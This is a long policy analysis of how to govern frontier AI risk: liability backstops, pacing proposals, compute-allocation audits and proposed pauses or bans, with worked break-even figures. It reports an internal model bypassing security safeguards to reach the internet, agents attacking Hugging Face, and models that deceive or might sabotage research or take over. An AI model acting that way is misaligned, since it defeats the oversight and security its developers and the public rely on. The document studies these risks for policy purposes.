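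In the same calculation for AI, a catastrophe could also cost more than the developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the law caps its liability at $20 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. With the cap, the developer and its insurers bear $2 million of it. Without the cap, the developer would bear $100 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The cap therefore removes $98 million a year of incentive to be careful, but the other $900 million would be missing even without it. A free backstop would make the problem worse, but abolishing it would leave most of the problem in place.

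Some kind of government backstop may be unavoidable. After a large enough disaster, a government would probably help the victims and might rescue the company as well. Developers and insurers know this, and they pay nothing for the protection. A formal backstop would at least let the government charge them for it.

Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium that reflects its risk, including the risk of extinction. The premium would in effect be a tax on dangerous conduct, and the money could pay for safety research. In the example, the right premium for losses above the $20 billion cap is $998 million a year. A developer that halved its risk would save about $499 million a year, far more than it could save on any private policy.

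This has the same weakness as Weil's damages, because somebody has to choose the probability. An official who thought the risk was 1 in a million would charge about $10 million, and companies would lobby hard for that official's estimate. A flat fee would be easier to set but would not reward anyone for being careful. Trout cites the federal oil spill fund, which collects a fixed tax on each barrel and pays victims without giving any one oil company a reason to prevent spills.

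The design should therefore depend on what the backstop is for. A flat fee is enough if the aim is only to pay victims quickly, as long as a regulator enforces safety separately. If the aim is to make developers more careful, the charge has to fall when the risk falls, and the government would need inspectors who could tell whether the risk had fallen.

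## Can development be slowed at an acceptable cost?

Liability and insurance let developers move as fast as they like, provided they can pay for the damage. Many people who work at AI companies now think the speed itself is dangerous. An audit or incident report helps only if somebody can act on it before the next model arrives. New models are arriving faster partly because AI helps build them, a feedback loop known in the field as recursive self-improvement.

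Pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development, delays better models for everyone, so it is more burdensome than targeted safeguards. It is less burdensome than a halt because companies keep training models and customers keep using existing ones. Whether the burden is acceptable depends on how much extra time a rule provides and what people do with it.

### From an open letter to a draft law

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (DW11, 2026, *DW11's Shortform*, LessWrong). The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a few of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives. Nobody had worked out in detail how to slow development.

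In August the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published four options. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). He said that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because of its growing role in building the next generation, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

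Amodei proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed about pacing and would admit evaluators too. OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

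On November 30 came a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk.
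3. Outside evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
4. A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency can lengthen the wait.
5. An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three mostly strengthen safeguards that already exist in some form, while the fourth and fifth would directly slow development. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the power to block training, combined with the thresholds, comes close to a license to train. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable".

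Anthropic also took steps of its own: it will wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to make future models more capable, and it delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and that Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

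### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists its options from easiest to hardest to enforce. The group would adopt them roughly in that order, but would choose only one of the middle two.

The easiest option is a temporary stop to training. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, which means running existing models to answer their requests. Enforcement would be fairly simple because any training would break the rule. Companies could still generate training data in advance and find ways to run models more efficiently. The group sees this as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready.

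A less drastic rule would set minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research. A company might have to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check that the customers were real and that the company wasn't training on their data or buying AI-generated data from outside.

The safety share is harder to check, because a regulator can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much work does both. The proposed answer is to make companies publish the code and results. A company would then have little reason to use the safety share for capabilities, since it would pay for the compute and its competitors would share the benefit. But it may also keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, which would make those experiments less useful.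 The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, let companies keep some secrets, and raise the share if the arrangement worked.

Alternatively, companies could keep using as much compute as they liked but do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would check whether a model's work counted as AI research. The public would often get a new model before the company could use it to build the next one. A new model would also have less opportunity to sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

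This rule has the most effect when progress is fastest. Suppose, for illustration, that the usefulness of new models for research doubles every three months. A nine-month-old model is then one-eighth as useful as a new one. If usefulness doubles only every 18 months, the old model is still about 70% as useful. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will amount to much should therefore expect the rule to be a small burden.

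The most ambitious option is a cap on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to catastrophe, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay under the cap by slowing down, but also by using a safer design or monitoring its agents better.

In the group's example, full-speed development takes AI from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. The ceiling is supposed to lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this works out at roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

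A monthly risk ceiling allows more total risk the longer the period lasts. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month have a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months. If the ceiling slows them so that the period lasts 30 months, the combined risk is 60%. Keeping it to 40% would require lowering the ceiling to about 0.57%. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk has to set a limit for the whole period or tighten the monthly one as the period gets longer.

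### Checking where the compute goes

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how an auditor could check a limit on research compute. The scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, who started it, and the model and data it used.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable and those that don't. A job that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work.
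3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an example of what a disclosure might look like before and after a company slows down:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
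|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They concede that the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong reason to cheat. A company could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or label capabilities work as something else. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%.

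If the measurement error is 6% of a company's compute, it matters much more for a tight limit than for a loose one. A company with a 15% limit could be using 21%, while one with a 5% limit could be using 11%, more than twice what the rule allows. The scheme would still be a large improvement, since outsiders now have to take a company's word for how it uses its chips. But a regulator shouldn't set a limit smaller than the measurement error.

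### How much time the rules would buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals and of Anthropic's own steps. Larsen and Dean (2026) give a rough estimate for a cap on research compute in the post introducing their auditing scheme on the project's blog.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
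|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for office work |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

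These are mostly medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants AI to slow down. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies apply them throughout, and the 60- to 90-day estimate assumes a start in January 2027 and a new wait for every small improvement. The differences between the estimates are still informative. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", and it may be a real commercial sacrifice when the leading companies are only a few months apart. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the world gains only a few days. A company's sacrifice is therefore a poor measure of how much a rule slows dangerous progress.

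### Should the limit apply to inputs or to danger?

In September, Amodei considered both compute limits and capability thresholds. By November he preferred thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit slows careful and careless companies equally. The AI Futures Project made much the same argument in its August paper for its risk ceiling, which it called the best regime if an agency could run it well. It also said that a fixed compute share provides most of its extra time early, when models are weaker and the time is less valuable.

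The group's blog published a critique of this approach on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Companies would therefore submit long and disputable arguments, and auditors under pressure would probably approve them. Westover also warns against waiting to slow down until a model looks dangerous, because efforts to slow down may work less well than expected. In the meantime, a thief could steal the methods for building the model, even if the company never deployed it. Westover would rather start now with a six-month lag on models used for AI research, a compute limit, or both.

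The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can measure the danger. If assessors could reliably distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, Amodei's approach would be better, because it would restrict only the companies that needed it. But METR's investigators needed days of work, with a lot of help from AI, to reconstruct a single incident that had already happened, and estimating the chance of an unprecedented one is much harder. Until assessors can make such estimates reliably, limits on inputs seem the better choice, even though they also slow some harmless work. They also leave less room for favoritism, since an official can't easily apply a compute limit unfairly to one company.

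*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) proposes combining input limits, safety tests and speed limits in sequence. Leicht worries that if nobody works out the details beforehand, frightened politicians will use something cruder, such as shutting down one or two labs. OpenAI's proposed common limit on pretraining loss might be one component, though *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) rates it below the other proposals.

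### Gan's model of who should pay

Safety research needs chips that could otherwise serve customers or train better models. The economist Li Gan asks which of these uses should be cut to free up chips. In Gan's model, one company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. As in the AI Futures Project's example, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined here as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

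In the model, some risk builds up every month that a capable AI system is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both from then on. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share of compute slows it by only about 29%.

A regulator then minimizes the chance of catastrophe within two limits. No capability can arrive more than 12 months late, and customers can't lose more than a fixed "service budget". In the main case, the budget is 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

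If customers give up that much and the company spends the extra safety compute early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If it was 25% to begin with, it falls to 14%. The two results are closer than they look. When small monthly risks add up to a total H, the chance of catastrophe is

p = 1 − e^(−H)

The plan cuts the accumulated risk, H, roughly in half in both cases. When the chance falls from 75% to 51%, H falls from about 1.39 to about 0.71. When the chance falls from 25% to 14%, H falls from about 0.29 to about 0.15.

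Gan assumes both the starting probability and how well safety research works, so the halving follows from those assumptions, and none of these figures is an estimate of the real risk. Still, a proposal might reduce the risk by much less than Gan calculates and be worth its cost. At the value of a life used earlier, a reduction of 0.011 percentage points, a thousandth of the smaller improvement, would be worth about $540 billion if the catastrophe killed every American. If AI services were worth $1 trillion a year to Americans (an invented figure), two months of them would be worth about $170 billion.

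The 51% and 14% figures also don't depend on slowing the frontier. When the safety research comes at customers' expense, capability research keeps its 50% share and every new capability arrives on schedule. In the main case, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research does less than one percentage point better. So the model's best-known result supports safety research more than it supports pacing.

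But the answer depends on how the company uses its compute. If capability research already takes a very large share, moving some of that compute to safety causes little delay and does less harm than taking it from customer service. Gan puts the threshold at a research share of about 64%, and cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research is the less harmful way to free compute for safety. Its advantage also increases as the service budget grows, because each further cut to service hurts customers more than the last.

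### Does extra time teach anyone anything?

Slowing development is useful only if people learn something in the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers very little about dangerous agents, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something relevant to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

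Economists have modeled this question and reached different answers. Gan's paper summarizes three of them:

- Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a technology's risks as time passes. It should then adopt the technology gradually, since waiting brings information.
- Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that people learn about the harms by using the technology. This generally favors faster adoption, because a technology that nobody uses teaches nobody anything. Thierer makes a similar argument for trial and error.
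- Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster development can lower the total risk if standing still is also dangerous.

Slowing development can increase the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every month until better AI can defend against it, and that developing that AI carries a single 2% risk. Waiting a year adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if people learn enough in that year to lower the 2% risk below 0.8%.

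The models differ mainly in what produces the learning, and each probably fits some kinds of danger. Using a chatbot can reveal that it gives bad medical advice, but use is a terrible way to find out whether an AI model would seize control if it could. To learn that, researchers need time and compute to experiment on AI models that can't yet succeed. Companies might learn very little about safety from a delay if they spend it on better data and chips.

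Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, study adoption, while pacing mainly restricts development. A government can encourage one and slow the other. Requiring companies to use a larger share of their compute to serve customers would spread existing models more widely. People would learn from using them while the next generation took longer to arrive. Compute shares therefore have an advantage over a simple delay in releasing models, because they address both the argument for learning through use and the argument for slowing down.

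### Could the United States slow down alone?

If the United States slows down and China doesn't, a less careful developer might reach dangerous capabilities first. The slowdown would then create a risk that could outweigh its benefit.

The AI Futures Project estimated in August that American companies were four to eight months ahead of China. It thought China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms. Slower American progress would also give them less to copy. American companies have poor protection against foreign spies, so China may steal what a company builds by racing ahead. Time spent on security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters. If China did get close, American companies could speed up again.

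These replies are reasonable for a delay of a few months but weaker for a longer one. A 15% cap on capabilities compute might delay the most dangerous period by about a year, which could use up the whole lead. Speeding up again would also require the government to know how close China was, and intelligence about secret training runs could easily be wrong.

Lifland doubts that a year or two of research will make superintelligence safe, and argues that the world needs many years and therefore an international agreement. On that view, the main benefits of an American slowdown are time to negotiate and a signal that the United States is serious. Amodei places more weight on tighter export controls on chips, which would slow China and preserve the American lead. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But the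 essays don't show that a purely American slowdown would be long enough to make the risk "very small", as Amodei hopes.

### Companies that set their own limits

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the winner of the race police it. He adds that Amodei was worried enough to write an essay but not enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them.

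The November essay partly answers this, since it calls for a law and an agency that could stop a training run. Anthropic's own steps are still voluntary, and it can end them at any time. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how far AI can surpass people, but Parekh notes that it gives government no role and includes no means of enforcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after its announcement. Investors don't seem to have expected the restraint to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

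Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait can still be useful as a trial, because it will show whether the company's staff can tell when they are using a model to improve the next one. Any legal waiting period would depend on that distinction. Evaluators should publish what they find, because the company has an interest in reporting that the trial went well.

Antitrust law could also make it hard for companies to slow down together. American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a promise to train weaker models could look like one. A safety motive might not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally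 challenging" and need government support.

A statute that imposed the same limit on every frontier company would largely solve this, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another. Until then, each company can adopt a limit independently, which is how Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal on pretraining loss. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so independent limits will probably be weaker than those most companies would accept together.

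### What customers and patients lose

Pacing wouldn't necessarily make AI services worse at first. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get more than twice as much compute as before, so existing models could become cheaper or faster. Later, though, people would have to wait for better models and the inventions that would have come from them. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, which makes any delay look harmful.

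Suppose, again with invented figures, that a year's delay costs Americans 10% of a year's output, or $3.2 trillion. Suppose also that a million Americans die because medicine is delayed, a loss of $14.2 trillion at the official value of a life. The total is $17.4 trillion. If the catastrophe is the death of every American, the delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.36 percentage points, or 1 in 280.

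For someone who thinks the risk is 10%, a year's delay would be justified if it removed just one twenty-eighth of that risk. For someone who thinks the risk is 0.1%, it would not be justified even if it eliminated the risk. Preventing a $300 billion attack on the internet, the kind of damage Amodei fears in the near term, could not justify a year's delay at this cost either. The case for a long slowdown therefore depends on much worse harms than the attack he uses to show that the danger is close.

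In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace says people worry far too much about overregulation and calls its stakes minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. That is true if the risk of extinction is several percent and the rules reduce it. But a million deaths from delayed medical advances would not be minuscule, and people who expect AI to greatly improve medicine have good reason to ask for evidence that a delay would help.

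Less evidence is needed to justify a shorter delay. If costs are proportional to time, a three-month delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.09 points. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days seems the most proportionate of the proposals for now. It would delay the automation of office work by only a few months and affect very few companies, and an agency could lengthen or shorten it as evidence came in. It would also slow AI most if recursive self-improvement turned out to be fast, which is when extra time would be most valuable.

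The waiting period could still be unjustified if it helped a reckless rival. If it raised the chance of such a rival taking the lead by 2 percentage points, and the rival's lead would add 20 points to the risk of extinction, the waiting period would add 0.4 points of risk. That is more than four times the reduction needed to justify a three-month delay.

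## When would a pause or a ban be proportionate?

A halt goes further than pacing, because companies stop training more capable models altogether. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, and the AI Futures Project would use one only as a stopgap. Others want a halt to last for decades or permanently.

Whether a pause or ban is proportionate depends on how long it lasts, what it forbids, what would end it, and how many countries take part. The arguments for a two-week stop at one company have little in common with those for a permanent worldwide ban.

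### What people have proposed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the first prominent call for a halt. Its open letter asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Industry leaders signed it, but as Druzin and colleagues note, no pause followed.

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement about superintelligence, which usually means AI that is much better than people at all intellectual tasks. They wanted governments to prohibit its development until there was a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement didn't explain how a prohibition would work. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted a treaty that does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues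 (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would:

- ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24;
- locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities;
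- restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating on the treaty easier.

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI, but the halt might last for decades. The treaty's upper limit on compute is one hundredth of California's threshold, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times that much.

OpenAI tried a much smaller halt on its own in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring. The company then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold.

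In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

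The bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Democrats won back control of Congress in November, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill. In September, he had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

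On November 12, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. One of the four, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban in September and called for a more measured approach.

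Other plaintiffs want narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a separate lawsuit accuses AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. A company could therefore be sued both for refusing to stop and for coordinating a slowdown.

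| Proposal | What stops | Who has to stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, voluntarily | At least six months pass |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | As many countries as possible | Superintelligence becomes safe to build |
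| OpenAI's pause | Some reinforcement learning | One company | Its own safeguards improve |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | The United States | A new department has staff and rules |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence | The United States | Nothing, unless Congress repeals it |
| Nonprofits' suit | New frontier models | Five companies | The court lifts its order |

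No government had imposed any of these halts by early December 2026.

The scope of a pause can also be much cruder. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, March 2026) presents a moratorium on data centers as a pause in AI development. Data centers also run existing models for customers, so the moratorium would hold back ordinary services too, and companies could still train new models in the data centers they already have.

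### The argument for stopping

The case for a halt under the catastrophe exception starts from the fact that extinction would be an enormous and irreversible loss. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. They point out that societies take strict precautions in industries such as nuclear power against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

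Some supporters of a pause or ban doubt that weaker measures would work. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue human goals. A licensing agency could refuse dangerous models only if it could recognize them. This argument gained some support in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the company had published a safety framework.

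A society that pauses can start again later, which is Sunstein's argument for keeping an option open. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies this argument both to halting AI development and to building the ability to halt it. The paper proposes that governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if they decide to. Someone who opposes stopping now can still support building the off switch.

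This is a serious argument, but a pause is less reversible than it sounds. A country may not regain a lead it gives up, and resuming development can't help patients who died waiting for a cure.

### The price of a long halt

The think tank ITIF (2026) called the Sanders-Casar proposal "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Its statement includes no estimate of these benefits, but they could be large.

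Suppose, as in the earlier example of a one-year delay, that each year without better AI costs Americans $3.2 trillion in output and a million lives, or $17.4 trillion in total. If the cost is the same every year and the catastrophe is the death of every American, the break-even cuts in risk are:

| Length of halt | Total cost | Break-even cut in the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $8.7 trillion | 0.18 points |
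| 2 years | $35 trillion | 0.72 points |
| 10 years | $174 trillion | 3.6 points |
| 30 years | $522 trillion | 10.7 points |

On these figures, someone who thinks the risk is 10% could justify a two-year halt if it removed about a fourteenth of that risk, but couldn't justify a 30-year halt even if it removed all of it. The cost of a long halt is probably higher than in the table, because an economy that misses out on faster growth falls further behind every year. Discounting would raise the break-even risk reductions if the danger were further away than the lost benefits, and lower them if it were closer.

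A narrower halt would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he expects medical breakthroughs from the technology. If half of those million lives a year depended on specialized medical AI that was exempt, the break-even cut for a ten-year halt would fall from 3.6 to 2.1 points. The exemption would have to be hard to abuse, since a company could call a very general model medical.

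### Jones on when to stop

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how long a society should wait before using advanced AI, or how long it should keep using it. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) calculates how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarizes Jones's findings that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and that people should accept a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

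An example with invented figures shows how such a model works. AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and a year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, another year of growth adds 0.1 to it. The 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 0.06, which is smaller than the gain, so society should continue. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. After 40 years, a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss has risen to 0.1, and society should stop. By then the total chance of extinction has reached 33%.

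Two changes make the answer far more cautious:

- If extra consumption loses its value faster (welfare is a constant minus 1/c, as in the example for the dismal theorem), society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.
- If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, whichever measure of welfare it uses.

Nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of two, so we can't use a model like this to decide whether to halt AI development. The model does show that a rich society has more reason to stop than a poor one, because the rich society gains less from further growth and has more to lose.

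### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of income. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In the simplest version of his model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it they have 1,400, because medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

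(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. That cutoff isn't a recommendation, and it is high mostly because a few very long lives can raise an average so much. If superintelligence extended the average to only 60 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait and work on safety. In this model, launching at once is usually best if the initial risk is low. If it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, but less than ten. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

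Whether a one-year pause is worthwhile depends on how large the AI risk is. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers a 50% risk by 5 percentage points, which outweighs the deaths of 2.5% of people in the meantime. It lowers a 10% risk by only 1 point, which does not outweigh those deaths.

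A simplified calculation along these lines shows which assumptions reverse the answer:

| Initial AI risk | Other assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Risk falls by a tenth each year, successful launch gives 1,400 years of life | None |
| 50% | The same | About 9 years |
| 50% | Risk falls by only a hundredth each year | None |
| 10% | Successful launch gives only 60 years of life | About 4 years |
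| 10% | People die at today's actual rate while they wait | About 4 years |
| 10% | Only the survival of humanity counts, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year | About 22 years |

The fifth row matters because the model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, while the actual rate is about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, among eight billion people). The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a delay of a few years by about a factor of three.

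The last row changes the moral view. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist, and he warns in the forum version that other important factors would affect the best timing all things considered. In 2003, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if the delays made extinction less likely. Someone who accepts the catastrophe exception mainly because of those generations should therefore give the 2026 paper's results little weight. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who reads the paper as mostly favoring haste, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

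For many settings of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Researchers could then study the system that worries them instead of a weaker one. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before deployment, so a pause then is useful only if the company can contain the system while studying it. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research.

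### Would rivals carry on?

In these models, humanity is a single decision-maker, but an actual halt would apply to particular countries. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

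A permanent American ban would give up decades of benefits in exchange for perhaps six months of delay. It could also leave a less careful developer in the lead. Supporters of the bill can reply that it directs the government to seek a worldwide ban and use export controls, and that a country that has stopped is more convincing when it asks others to stop. These arguments support a short pause during negotiations, but they are a poor reason to continue it if the negotiations fail.

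The MIRI treaty deals with rivals directly, but countries that don't trust each other would need to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into finding the computers, checking that known computers aren't doing a large training run, and checking that the results of model tests are authentic. Large data centers are hard to hide because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. But the paper assumes strong political support for international cooperation, which did not exist at the end of 2026.

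Inspecting chips is also not enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that if a treaty controlled only compute, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rises sixfold a year. At that rate, after about 15 months developers could train a model outside the Sanders-Casar pause that was as capable as one trained today with 10^26 operations, unless the new department had set its rules by then. The MIRI treaty tries to prevent such gains by restricting research, but research is much harder to verify than the use of chips.

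### A sudden jump when the halt ends

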